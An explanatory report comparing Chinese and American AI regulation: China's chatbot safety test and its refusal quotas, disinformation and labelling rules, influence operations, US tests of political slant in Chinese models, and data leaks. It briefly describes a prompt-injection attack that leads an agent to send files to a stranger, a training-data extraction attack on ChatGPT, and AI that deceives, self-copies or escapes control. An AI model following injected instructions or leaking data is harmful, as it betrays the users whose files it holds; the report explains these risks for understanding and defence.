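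Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, with help from the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies. The three classes remain, although their English names vary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses "endogenous" for inherent risks. TC260's English contents page translates *yansheng* (衍生) as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next.

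The main addition is a framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. It takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the principles of risk grading. The preface explains the addition by saying that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that closer links between AI and the physical world let dangers spread there from the network. It also describes signs that AI is starting to accelerate its own development through "recursive" self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control.

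### Grading a risk

Framework 2.0 introduced a method for grading risks based on the system's level of intelligence, the nature of the application and its scale. There are five grades, which SESEC lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

A school might use a language model to help pupils with homework. If every school in the province adopts it, the scale of use increases. If a gas company uses the same model to regulate pressure in its pipes, the nature of the application changes, and the grade should presumably rise too. A model's grade can therefore change with its use. Biden's reporting rule instead depended on the computing power used to train a model, regardless of what the developer later did with it. The Chinese method suits a regulator of hospitals or power grids, but it is less obviously useful for a very capable model that nobody has put to use yet.

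TC260 had proposed something closer to the American approach in 2024, when version 1.0 recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but didn't give a number.

The grading method is still rather abstract. Sheehan and Singer describe it as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and TC260's drafters expect each sector's regulators to adapt it. The planned national standard on grading is supposed to make the method more specific.

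### The 31 risks that companies test for

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has a different kind of list. Its 31 risks, in CSET's translation, fall into five classes:

- **Violations of "core socialist values" (8):** inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the country's image; separatism, or damage to national unity and social stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; and any other content that laws and regulations prohibit.
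- **Discrimination (9):** by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region of origin, gender, age, occupation or health, plus any other kind.
- **Commercial violations (5):** infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition; and other violations.
- **Violations of other people's rights (7):** harm to someone's physical or mental health; unauthorised use of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information; and other infringements.
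- **Failure to meet the needs of specialised services (2):** grossly inaccurate content, and content that is not grossly wrong but is too unreliable to help the user. These apply to services such as medical information, psychological counselling, financial information and critical infrastructure.

The Party's "core socialist values" are an official set of twelve, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The eight risks under that heading are mostly kinds of speech that Chinese law already restricts, not the opposites of the twelve values.

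The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, but this standard also sets unequal minimum quotas for the test materials.

| Class | Number of risks | Test questions per risk | Filter keywords per risk | "Must refuse" questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | No minimum | No minimum |
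| Other people's rights | 7 | 20 | No minimum | No minimum |
| Specialised services | 2 | 20 | No minimum | No minimum |

Separatism therefore requires at least 50 test questions and 200 keywords, while trade secrets require 20 questions and no keywords. Part of the difference may be practical, because a filter can catch a banned slogan more easily than a breach of privacy, but that would not explain why the question quotas also differ. Each discrimination risk requires as many questions as subversion, though many Western accounts of Chinese AI rules overlook discrimination.

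### Taking the test

Imagine a start-up in Hangzhou that wants to launch a text chatbot in Chinese and English. Following the methods in CSET's translation, it would go through these steps:

1. **Check each source of training data.** Before collecting from a website, supplier or dataset, the company examines a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it contains any of the first 29 risks, the company can't use that source. It repeats the check after collection.
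2. **Filter and sample the whole collection.** People inspect at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96 percent must be clean. Software inspects at least 10 percent of all the data, and there the pass rate is 98 percent.
3. **Build a keyword library.** It has at least 10,000 entries, and staff update it at least once a week.
4. **Write the exam.** The question bank has at least 2,000 questions, covers all 31 risks and both languages, and gets an update at least once a month.
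5. **Examine the model.** The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random and people judge the answers. At least 90 percent must be free of all 31 risks. It then does the same with at least 1,000 questions and automatic checks.
6. **Test what the model refuses.** The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it shouldn't, and draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second.

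With samples of 300 questions, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A developer therefore can't pass by making the chatbot refuse all questions about politics. The model should presumably explain how the National People's Congress works but refuse to draft a leaflet calling for the Party's overthrow. Explaining is harder for the developer, because the model has to discuss the political system at length without producing anything from the first class of risks.

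The 90 percent pass rate applies to all the questions together, not to each class of risk, so a model can do badly on one class and still pass. The quotas for individual risks add up to 1,130 questions, so a company with the minimum bank of 2,000 can choose the subject of the other 870. If it wrote only the required 400 on core socialist values, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. The model could get half of those wrong and still pass, provided it made no other mistakes. A model that bad would probably fail the refusal test, since the forbidden questions in that test cover the same political risks. But a company that writes its own exam has a reason to make it easy, and the minimum numbers don't control how hard the questions are.

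The list of 31 risks and the test methods are both in appendices marked "for reference". In the 2024 version, the list was "normative", meaning it formed part of the requirements. The list still affects the requirements despite this change, because the 90 percent rule is in the main text, where a note defines a clean answer in terms of the 31 risks.

After passing, the company still has to keep staff to monitor the service, look out for malicious inputs, and assess the model again after an important update. It must also act against users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. In 2024 TC260 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets the company set its own.

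### How the test became a gate

The standard is binding on chatbot companies only because of the 2023 Interim Measures, which the CAC issued with six other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. The security assessment in Article 17 applies to providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and they must also file with the authorities.

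TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), the forerunner of the national standard, requires a provider filing a model to assess itself, or hire someone else to do it, and to submit a report. For each requirement, the report must give a verdict of "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. A provider that does not meet a requirement can argue that other measures achieve the same effect, or explain how it plans to comply.

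If the company did the assessment itself, at least three people must sign the report: its legal representative, the manager in charge of the safety assessment and the manager in charge of the legal part. Their signatures make it hard for senior staff to claim later that they didn't know what the chatbot was likely to write.

TC260-003 also required any company that built its service on another developer's foundation model to choose one that was already on file. In effect, this kept American models out of public chatbots in China unless their developers filed too. TC260-003 told companies to assess whether their supply of chips, software and computing power was stable, which reflects the same concern about foreign restrictions as Framework 1.0.

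China's pre-release check covers only services to the public in mainland China, so it does not apply to a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research, however capable. This suits a regulator worried about what millions of people will read. California's SB 53, which applies according to the computing power used in training, is better suited to dangers that arise before release.

### National security and emergency planning

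Chinese leaders also treat AI as something the state itself should prepare for. Xi Jinping's "holistic" concept of national security has political security as its foundation and covers some twenty fields, including food, the deep sea and AI. AI's inclusion is less significant as securitisation than it sounds, because a listed field can still be subject to ordinary administration.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and drugs. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 includes AI risks in the same planning system as epidemics and cyberattacks. At the Politburo's AI meeting that April, Xi asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. None of this sets a numerical standard for companies, but it gives officials a reason to plan for AI accidents.

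An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, one of China's main statutes on digital security. The new article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Its duties fall on the state, and it leaves the detail to regulators.

Those regulators have been careful about adding binding rules. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to follow its generative AI rules with more binding ones, and was instead keeping its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. But labelling of AI-generated content went from the framework into mandatory rules within a year, and in December 2025 the CAC released draft rules on human-like companion chatbots for comment, three months after Framework 2.0 warned of emotional dependence.

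### Risks without a pass mark

Most of the risks that TC260 added to its list in 2025 and 2026 have no counterpart in the scored part of the standard. A company doesn't need to show that its model won't displace workers, waste electricity or escape human control. Weapons are a partial exception, because instructions for making a nerve agent could count as promoting terrorism or as "other" prohibited content, but they have no heading or quota of their own.

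The standard goes beyond content. Inspectors can check whether a company looks for backdoors in its model, keeps backups and separates its training systems from the ones that serve users. They do this mostly by reading documents and logs, whereas the model's answers get a numerical score.

TC260-003 covered slightly more of the wider range of risks. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 national standard has no such clause, although Sheehan and Singer found more concern with these dangers in the September 2025 framework. The clause may have been left out for practical reasons, since it came with no test and it is hard to check whether providers "exercise caution".

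Two other explanations for the gap seem stronger. First, China's binding rules give priority to political content, which Sheehan and Singer did not expect to change. Second, they judged in 2025 that China's testing of frontier risks lagged behind America's, and a regulator can't set a sensible pass mark for a risk that nobody knows how to measure well. The gap doesn't look like a quarrel between censors and safety experts either, because Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who praised Framework 2.0 for bringing existential risks into policy, is among the named drafters of TC260-003.

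The difficulty is greatest with agents. The preface to TC260's version 3.0 describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, but the test that determines a model's score still consists of questions and answers. An agent could answer all 2,000 questions acceptably and still delete a company's customer records once it is put to work.

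## What does each government mean by dangerous information?

China's chatbot standard lists "false and harmful information" among its political risks, and NIST lists "information integrity" among its twelve risks of generative AI. Both seem to refer to disinformation, a word that combines three questions: whether the content is false, whether it comes from a foreign government hiding its role, and whether it could cause panic, protest or disorder.

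Chinese regulators worry most about information that could cause disorder. Until 2024, American officials focused on information from hidden foreign sources, and worried about fakes mainly around elections. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has closed or cut back several federal offices that dealt with foreign influence, and it now treats political slant in American and Chinese AI models as a danger.

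Four cases show how far the three questions can come apart.

| Case | False? | Foreign and hidden source? | Threat to order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI video of a glass bridge collapsing in Hunan, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, according to Chinese police |
| AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in a primary, January 2024 | Yes | Hidden, but American | To an election |
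| AI recording of the businessman Terry Gou endorsing a candidate in Taiwan, January 2024 | Yes | Yes, Chinese | To an election |
| A Chinese influencer's talk of graduates' poor job prospects, 2025 | Nobody has shown that it was | No | Apparently, in the regulator's view |

### China's rules on opinion and mobilisation

The security assessment for Chinese chatbots applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation". The CAC had already defined this phrase in a 2018 regulation, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). The definition covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and any other service that lets people express opinions publicly or could incite them to "engage in specific activities", but it does not mention whether the content is true.

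An app that only displays recipes probably falls outside the definition. If the company adds a group chat, it has to assess the risks and file a report before switching the chat on. This applies even if every recipe is accurate, because the chat lets strangers organise. The company must do another assessment and file a report within 30 working days if a surge in users greatly increases the app's power to mobilise people, or if unlawful content spreads there and shows that its safeguards are too weak.

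The assessment covers how the company verifies users' real identities, what it logs about their devices and network addresses, and how it would help the police and state security. One item is the "risk of losing control over social mobilization". The regulation made companies inspect themselves more often but, as DigiChina pointed out, put no new limits on what individuals could post.

Other rules limit content, and a chatbot can break them even with an accurate answer. Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) bans "fake and harmful information" along with the other political content in the chatbot standard, such as content that harms the nation's image.

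In the national standard, TC260 defines truth in an unusual way, asking developers to make output conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two are the same for the boiling point of water, but they may differ for a disputed event in recent Chinese history.

### Deepfakes and labels

China regulated deepfakes before ChatGPT-style services reached its public. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover AI-made text, sound, images and video. Providers must verify users' identities, review users' inputs and the service's outputs, and report illegal material. If someone uses the service to spread false information, the provider must also help dispel the rumour. Anyone who edits another person's face or voice needs that person's separate consent.

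Article 6 bans content that harms the nation's image or disturbs economic or social order, whether or not it is true, and separately bans fake news. In effect, the regulator judges reposted synthetic news by its publisher. The South China Morning Post's *China's internet censors target technology behind deepfakes* explains that the source must be on a government list of approved outlets, which had 1,358 names in late 2022.

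The duty to label AI content followed on 1 September 2025. Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), providers add a visible or audible label to content that might mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. A platform such as a video site then checks each upload:

1. If the metadata contains the hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
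2. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the content, it tells them that the content may be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected.

Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. However, a provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, so the authorities can still find out who made the file even if viewers see no warning.

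Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* that the labeling rule is meant to curb false and harmful information and make content easier to trace. Companies complied quickly. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that when users copy text from Zhipu AI's Qingyan chatbot, a disclaimer is copied with it.

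This labelling rule is the easiest of China's information rules to defend to an American audience, and California passed a law in 2024 with similar visible and hidden labels. But the labels show how content was made, not whether it is true, so an accurate weather map made with AI needs a label while a rumour typed by hand does not.

### Rumours, and true things that are unwelcome

The CAC began its latest campaign against AI misuse in April 2026. In the first phase, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), regulators removed more than 6 million items and nine open-source datasets, and acted against 26,000 accounts and 14,000 AI products. By September, they had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against another 49,000 accounts in the second phase. These totals are a poor measure of disinformation because Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI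 misuse* (2026) also lists violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children among the campaign's targets.

Individual police cases are more informative. The bridge video came from a man surnamed Ma, who showed tourists fleeing as the glass broke and told viewers it was safer to stay at home. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that, according to police, Ma wanted followers, caused public panic and now faces criminal measures. During the August floods, a man in Shenzhen used AI to alter official typhoon notices, which police said affected relief work. Two other users invented a food courier who still had ten deliveries to make in the typhoon and ended up clinging to a utility pole, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors* (2026).

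Chinese police also protect companies from online rumors. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes two men who faked car crashes with AI and a third who, without using AI, falsely claimed that a carmaker's genuine video was AI-generated.

None of these cases involves a foreign government. Most of the culprits seem to have wanted clicks, and American police would probably not have pursued several of them. But all of the content was false, so these cases are the less controversial part of Chinese enforcement.

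Chinese authorities can also penalize posts about hardship that nobody has shown to be false. In September 2025 the CAC opened a two-month campaign against "maliciously inciting negative emotions", which targeted group antagonism, fear and anxiety, online hostility, and excessive pessimism. On the first day Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer with 65 million followers, lost all his accounts. The authorities gave no reason. In *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, Wang (2025) thinks the likely cause was Zhang's frequent talk of how hard it is for graduates to find work. When Zhang came back a month later, he told viewers that graduates from any field could find satisfying jobs.

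That explanation is an inference, though the timing and the change of message fit it. Wang describes the result as an "authorized reality", in which the state treats real frustration over jobs or relations between the sexes as malicious, and sometimes as foreign manipulation. This is a fairly pure case of securitisation, in which officials treat talking about an economic problem, such as youth unemployment, as a threat to national security.

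One defender of the campaign, in The New York Times' *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics*, argues that tiredness and anxiety are real and deserve respect, but that nobody should amplify them for traffic. People do make money from outrage, in China and elsewhere. But the campaign's criteria are vague, and according to Wang, platforms have responded by deleting or throttling posts indiscriminately.

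### The charge of censorship against Beijing

Critics argue that China's information rules are political censorship in the name of safety. China Media Project examined sample test questions marketed as a supplement to the chatbot standard. A body that played a key role in drafting the standard helped write the questions. They classify human-rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. Academic research or public art can fall under the category of terrorism and extremism.

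The researchers then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead offered statements about the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen named some and also praised official initiatives. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed.

Beijing's best reply to critics is that false notices during a typhoon can get people hurt, that faked crashes damage real companies, and that the standard also limits how often a chatbot may refuse legitimate questions about Chinese politics. This is a good answer on typhoons, but it doesn't help with the Uyghur question, because a list of cultural programmes doesn't deceive or endanger anyone. The critics are right that the rules protect the Party as well as the public, but the concern with fakes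 is not only a pretext.

### American concern up to 2024

American officials had a legal reason to focus on who was speaking rather than whether the speech was true, because the First Amendment protects much false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and declined to treat falsehood alone as enough to lose that protection. A foreign government's covert campaign is easier to act against. Prosecutors can charge people who secretly work for foreign states, and intelligence agencies can expose fake accounts without judging the opinions they post.

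Generative AI added a second worry, that anyone could now fake a candidate. A robocall in New Hampshire that imitated Biden's voice seemed to confirm this in January 2024. A Democratic political consultant, not a foreign actor, had commissioned the call. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing law on robocalls covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant $6 million. No federal law banned election deepfakes in general.

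The intelligence agencies still focused mostly on foreign operations. Defense One reports that at the 2024 hearing on the threat assessment, Brett Holmgren, a State Department intelligence official, warned that generative AI would "lower the barrier" for states and others with few resources to interfere in elections. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia was using AI in its influence efforts in Ukraine. That year's written assessment also warned that governments would use generative AI against their critics abroad.

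The agencies did not think AI had transformed the problem. In September 2024, six weeks before the presidential election, Haines's office called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool".

Third Way, a Washington think tank, wrote during this period in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* that China worries information will be too real, while America worries it will be too fake. The claim about China fits the Zhang Xuefeng case well but the bridge video poorly. The claim about America was accurate until Biden left office.

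### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back, Trump signed an order against "federal censorship". It accused the Biden administration of using the fight against misinformation and disinformation as cover for suppressing Americans' speech. The closures came quickly:

- In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave.
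- In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office against foreign information manipulation, the successor to its Global Engagement Center.
- In August Tulsi Gabbard announced deep cuts at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, including to its Foreign Malign Influence Center.

Defense One adds that Republicans pressed social media companies to stop moderating content and forced universities to give up monitoring programmes.

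The change also reached technical guidance. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions for NIST's outside research partners had dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin, and had added "reducing ideological bias" as a priority. The AI Action Plan in July called on NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework. By March 2026 the intelligence agencies had left AI disinformation out of their annual assessment, and Defense One reported that there was no meaningful discussion of it at the Senate hearing. Agencies can stop writing about a subject because their political leaders dislike it, so the omission doesn't prove that they think the threat has gone.

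The administration set out its own concern about information in an order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of an ideology that distorts output, and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders.

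A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. It can comply partly by disclosing its instructions to the model, which is much less demanding than a Chinese filing. The order covers only what the government buys, but few developers would want to maintain a separate model for the government, so its terms could influence what the public uses. Officials still have to decide which answers are neutral, which is awkward for an administration that objects to officials judging what is true on social media.

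The US government remains concerned about deepfakes when the victim is an identifiable person. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent to their publication. The act covers real photographs as well as fakes, so it depends on consent rather than falsity.

US states continued to focus on the older concern about elections. Texas passed the first law on election deepfakes in 2019, and by 2025 more than half the states had one. Most of these laws either ban deceptive fakes of candidates shortly before a vote or require a disclosure. Courts have begun to limit them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one because it conflicted with the statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and the other because it violated the First Amendment.

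### The free-speech objection to counter-disinformation work

The objection behind the retreat predates Trump's second term. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security disbanded its new Disinformation Governance Board after critics argued, in Third Way's summary, that the government has no business dictating the truth. Officials make mistakes, and they have an interest in which claims count as false. A company may not feel free to refuse when the FBI asks it to delete a post. Rubio said the State Department office had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans.

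Defenders of the work reply that most of it concerned foreign accounts and audiences, and that Americans can still express the same opinions under their own names when the government tells a platform about a Russian network. They also point to the main lawsuit, *Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court dismissed in June 2024 because the plaintiffs could not adequately link federal pressure to the moderation they complained of. The Court did not decide whether such pressure would be lawful.

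The objection is strong against a board that rules on what is true, but much weaker against a unit that identifies hidden foreign sponsors. The administration relied largely on arguments against ruling on truth when it closed offices that identified such sponsors.

### Covert campaigns by both governments

The best-documented Chinese influence operations that used AI reached few people. Microsoft attributed the fake Terry Gou recording to a long-running Chinese network, often called Spamouflage, and said this was the first time it had seen a state use AI-made content to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube removed the recording before many people had heard it. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that the same network had used its models to write posts in several languages and to debug code. OpenAI rated that campaign and four others no higher than two on a six-point scale, which runs from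 posts that stay within one community to campaigns that change policy or risk violence.

In February 2025 OpenAI described a later, more successful operation, in which a Chinese group used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States and placed them in mainstream Latin American news outlets. The same year, researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy denied wrongdoing. The profiles are evidence of preparation, but they don't show that the company reached an audience.

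All these measurements miss some activity. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and a Chinese operator can now run a capable open-weight model that no American company can observe. Models are also far better than they were in 2024. The record so far gives no reason for alarm, but it is a weak guide to 2027, especially as the US government has cut back the offices that kept it.

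Beijing makes the reverse accusation. In September 2025 the Xinhua Institute, a state think tank, argued in a report that American "cognitive warfare" was colonising minds around the world. Wang notes that the report came out about two weeks before the campaign against negative emotions, and argues that the campaign served as the domestic remedy for the foreign threat the report described.

The accusation has some basis. Reuters found in 2024 that the Pentagon had run at least 300 fake accounts from 2020 into 2021 to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. In 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied a set of covert pro-Western accounts, which Meta later linked to people associated with the US military. Some of the accounts used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. Most posts from the set got at most a handful of likes or shares, and only 19 percent of the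 accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

Each government has done what it accuses the other of, and neither seems to have done it very well. The Xinhua Institute goes well beyond this evidence when it extends "cognitive warfare" from fake accounts to the spread of Western ideas in general. Chinese students can complain about job prospects without an American officer prompting them.

### Do Chinese models repeat the Party's line?

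Washington has kept one active programme on foreign political messages, and it covers AI models rather than social media accounts. A government memo described in Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) showed that the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models standard questions in Chinese and English and grading how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions.

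CAISI published its first results in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, using 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as the American models.

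The underlying percentages are smaller than that ratio might suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. It measured the average share of Party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports about 26 percent agreement in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. Kimi's 26 percent is not directly comparable with DeepSeek V3.1's 12 percent because the questions had changed.

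CAISI is not a disinterested examiner. It decides which statements count as Party narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But researchers outside the US government have found the same tendency:

- SpeechMap.ai put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, and found more state bias in Chinese, as China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes.
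- CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found that the slant extends to other countries. On politically sensitive topics Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question.
- Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports tests of models from ten companies, and finds subtle guidance on religion and culture as well as silence on forbidden subjects.
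- CEPA, a Washington research institute, describes an Estonian test in which DeepSeek's model answered a question about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, by adding that China had always supported peace and dialogue.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* and CAISI's test of Kimi differ on whether a model's answers depend on the language of the prompt. The paper tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found almost the same refusals and official answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The results may differ because the tests used different models and questions, or because companies add filters to their public chatbots that are absent when a tester runs the model directly.

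This slant is to be expected in models whose developers have to pass China's tests. If a Hangzhou developer's model answers in a way that avoids "undermining national unity," CAISI may well count the answer as a Party talking point. Both governments now examine the political content of AI answers, but a Chinese developer must pass the tests to launch its chatbot at home, while a poor CAISI score is only a warning to customers.

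It is harder to tell how many people these answers reach. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. But many people who download a model use it for programming and never ask about Taiwan. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of DeepSeek R1's downloads after a month.

It is also unclear whether the slant is growing. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from an American think tank, argues that Chinese models' alignment with the Party is deepening. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the month before, does not help to check this because it covers only capability and cost.

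## What do leaks of secrets and company data mean on each side?

The Chinese and American governments have given their staff almost the same instruction not to put secrets into a chatbot that runs on somebody else's computers, so the fear of leaking state secrets is not distinctively Chinese. They differ more in what else they protect. Beijing's warnings are mostly about documents held by its own officials, researchers and companies. Washington also wants to keep Americans' personal data away from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American AI models.

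### How a document gets out

Suppose an engineer at a state-owned shipyard wants a summary of a test report on a new propeller.

1. The engineer pastes the report into a chatbot on the public internet.
2. The text goes to the provider's servers, possibly in another country, and the provider stores it.
3. The provider may train a later model on the text, or sell it to a company that does.
4. An outsider obtains it by hacking the provider or bribing its staff. A government might simply order the provider to hand it over.

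Officials who guard secrets usually count step 2 as a leak because the shipyard no longer controls who can read the report, even though a foreign navy gains nothing until step 4.

The model itself can also leak text. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to produce passages from its training data instead. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. But they couldn't choose which passages came out, so hacking the server would be a better way to steal a particular document, such as the propeller report.

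An AI agent can leak data without anyone pasting it in. An engineer gives the agent access to a folder or mailbox so that it can work alone. If the agent then opens a web page or email with hidden instructions, it may follow them and send a file to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports that China's cyber emergency team, CNCERT, warned in June 2026 that malicious add-ons for agents, called "skills", can also expose sensitive data.

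### The Ministry of State Security's warnings

The Ministry of State Security has warned about AI tools since at least August 2024. *网络安全专家解读办公云文件泄密风险* (Guo, 2024) reports that the ministry named AI writing apps as a danger, alongside cloud assistants, work chat groups and apps that extract text from photos. Some staff had typed in only fragments of classified files, assuming this was safe. The ministry said that the apps automatically collect what users enter to learn from it, and that foreign spies can easily steal the data.

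In July 2025 the ministry added a case, which AFP's *China warns public workers against 'showing off' state secrets online* (2025) reported at the time. To save effort on a report, a researcher surnamed Li uploaded core data and experimental results to an AI app. The ministry's text, which CCTV.com's *某科研机构人员违规使用AI软件导致泄密 国安部最新披露* (2026) reproduces, calls this a leak of classified information and says Li was "severely dealt with". It doesn't name the app or identify anyone who obtained the data, so on this evidence Li's case stopped at step 2.

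Official outlets were still using Li as their example in June 2026, which suggests that they had few other cases they could publish. Kuai Keji's *电脑无密码连外网 工作人员用AI分析文件致泄密* (2026) recounts a second case, which the secrecy authorities described on their social media account that month. An official surnamed Wang used a popular open-source AI tool to analyse internal files without a security review. Wang's computer was connected to the internet and had no password, and users at overseas addresses read and downloaded the files. This leak did reach foreigners, but the unprotected computer seems to have mattered more than the AI.

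The Ministry of State Security also warned in June about "AI relay stations", Chinese websites that resell access to many models through a single account. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) explains that developers use them to reach Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which neither company officially offers in mainland China. The ministry's *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026) says that some operators keep users' data and sell it to other AI companies for training, while others send it abroad without the required security assessment, which could expose "personal privacy, commercial secrets and even state secrets".

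Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, treats AI both as a tool for spies and as a way for careless people to expose documents. In a September 2026 article, Chen warned that AI web crawlers and profiling systems can help foreign intelligence services collect state data, trade secrets and personal information, according to Syzov (2026), in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*. Chen listed six risks and put the threat to political, institutional and ideological security first, ahead of leaks, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

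### State secrets, important data and trade secrets

Chinese law has several categories of information that people should not leak, and the consequences of uploading a file depend on its category.

| Category | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| State secret | Matters of national security and interests that only certain people may know for a set period; there are three grades | State bodies, under the secrecy law |
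| Work secret | Internal official matters that are not state secrets but whose leak would still do harm | State bodies |
| Important data | Data whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health | Regulators for each industry and region |
| Trade secret | Commercially valuable information that its owner takes steps to keep confidential | The company, and a court if there is a dispute |

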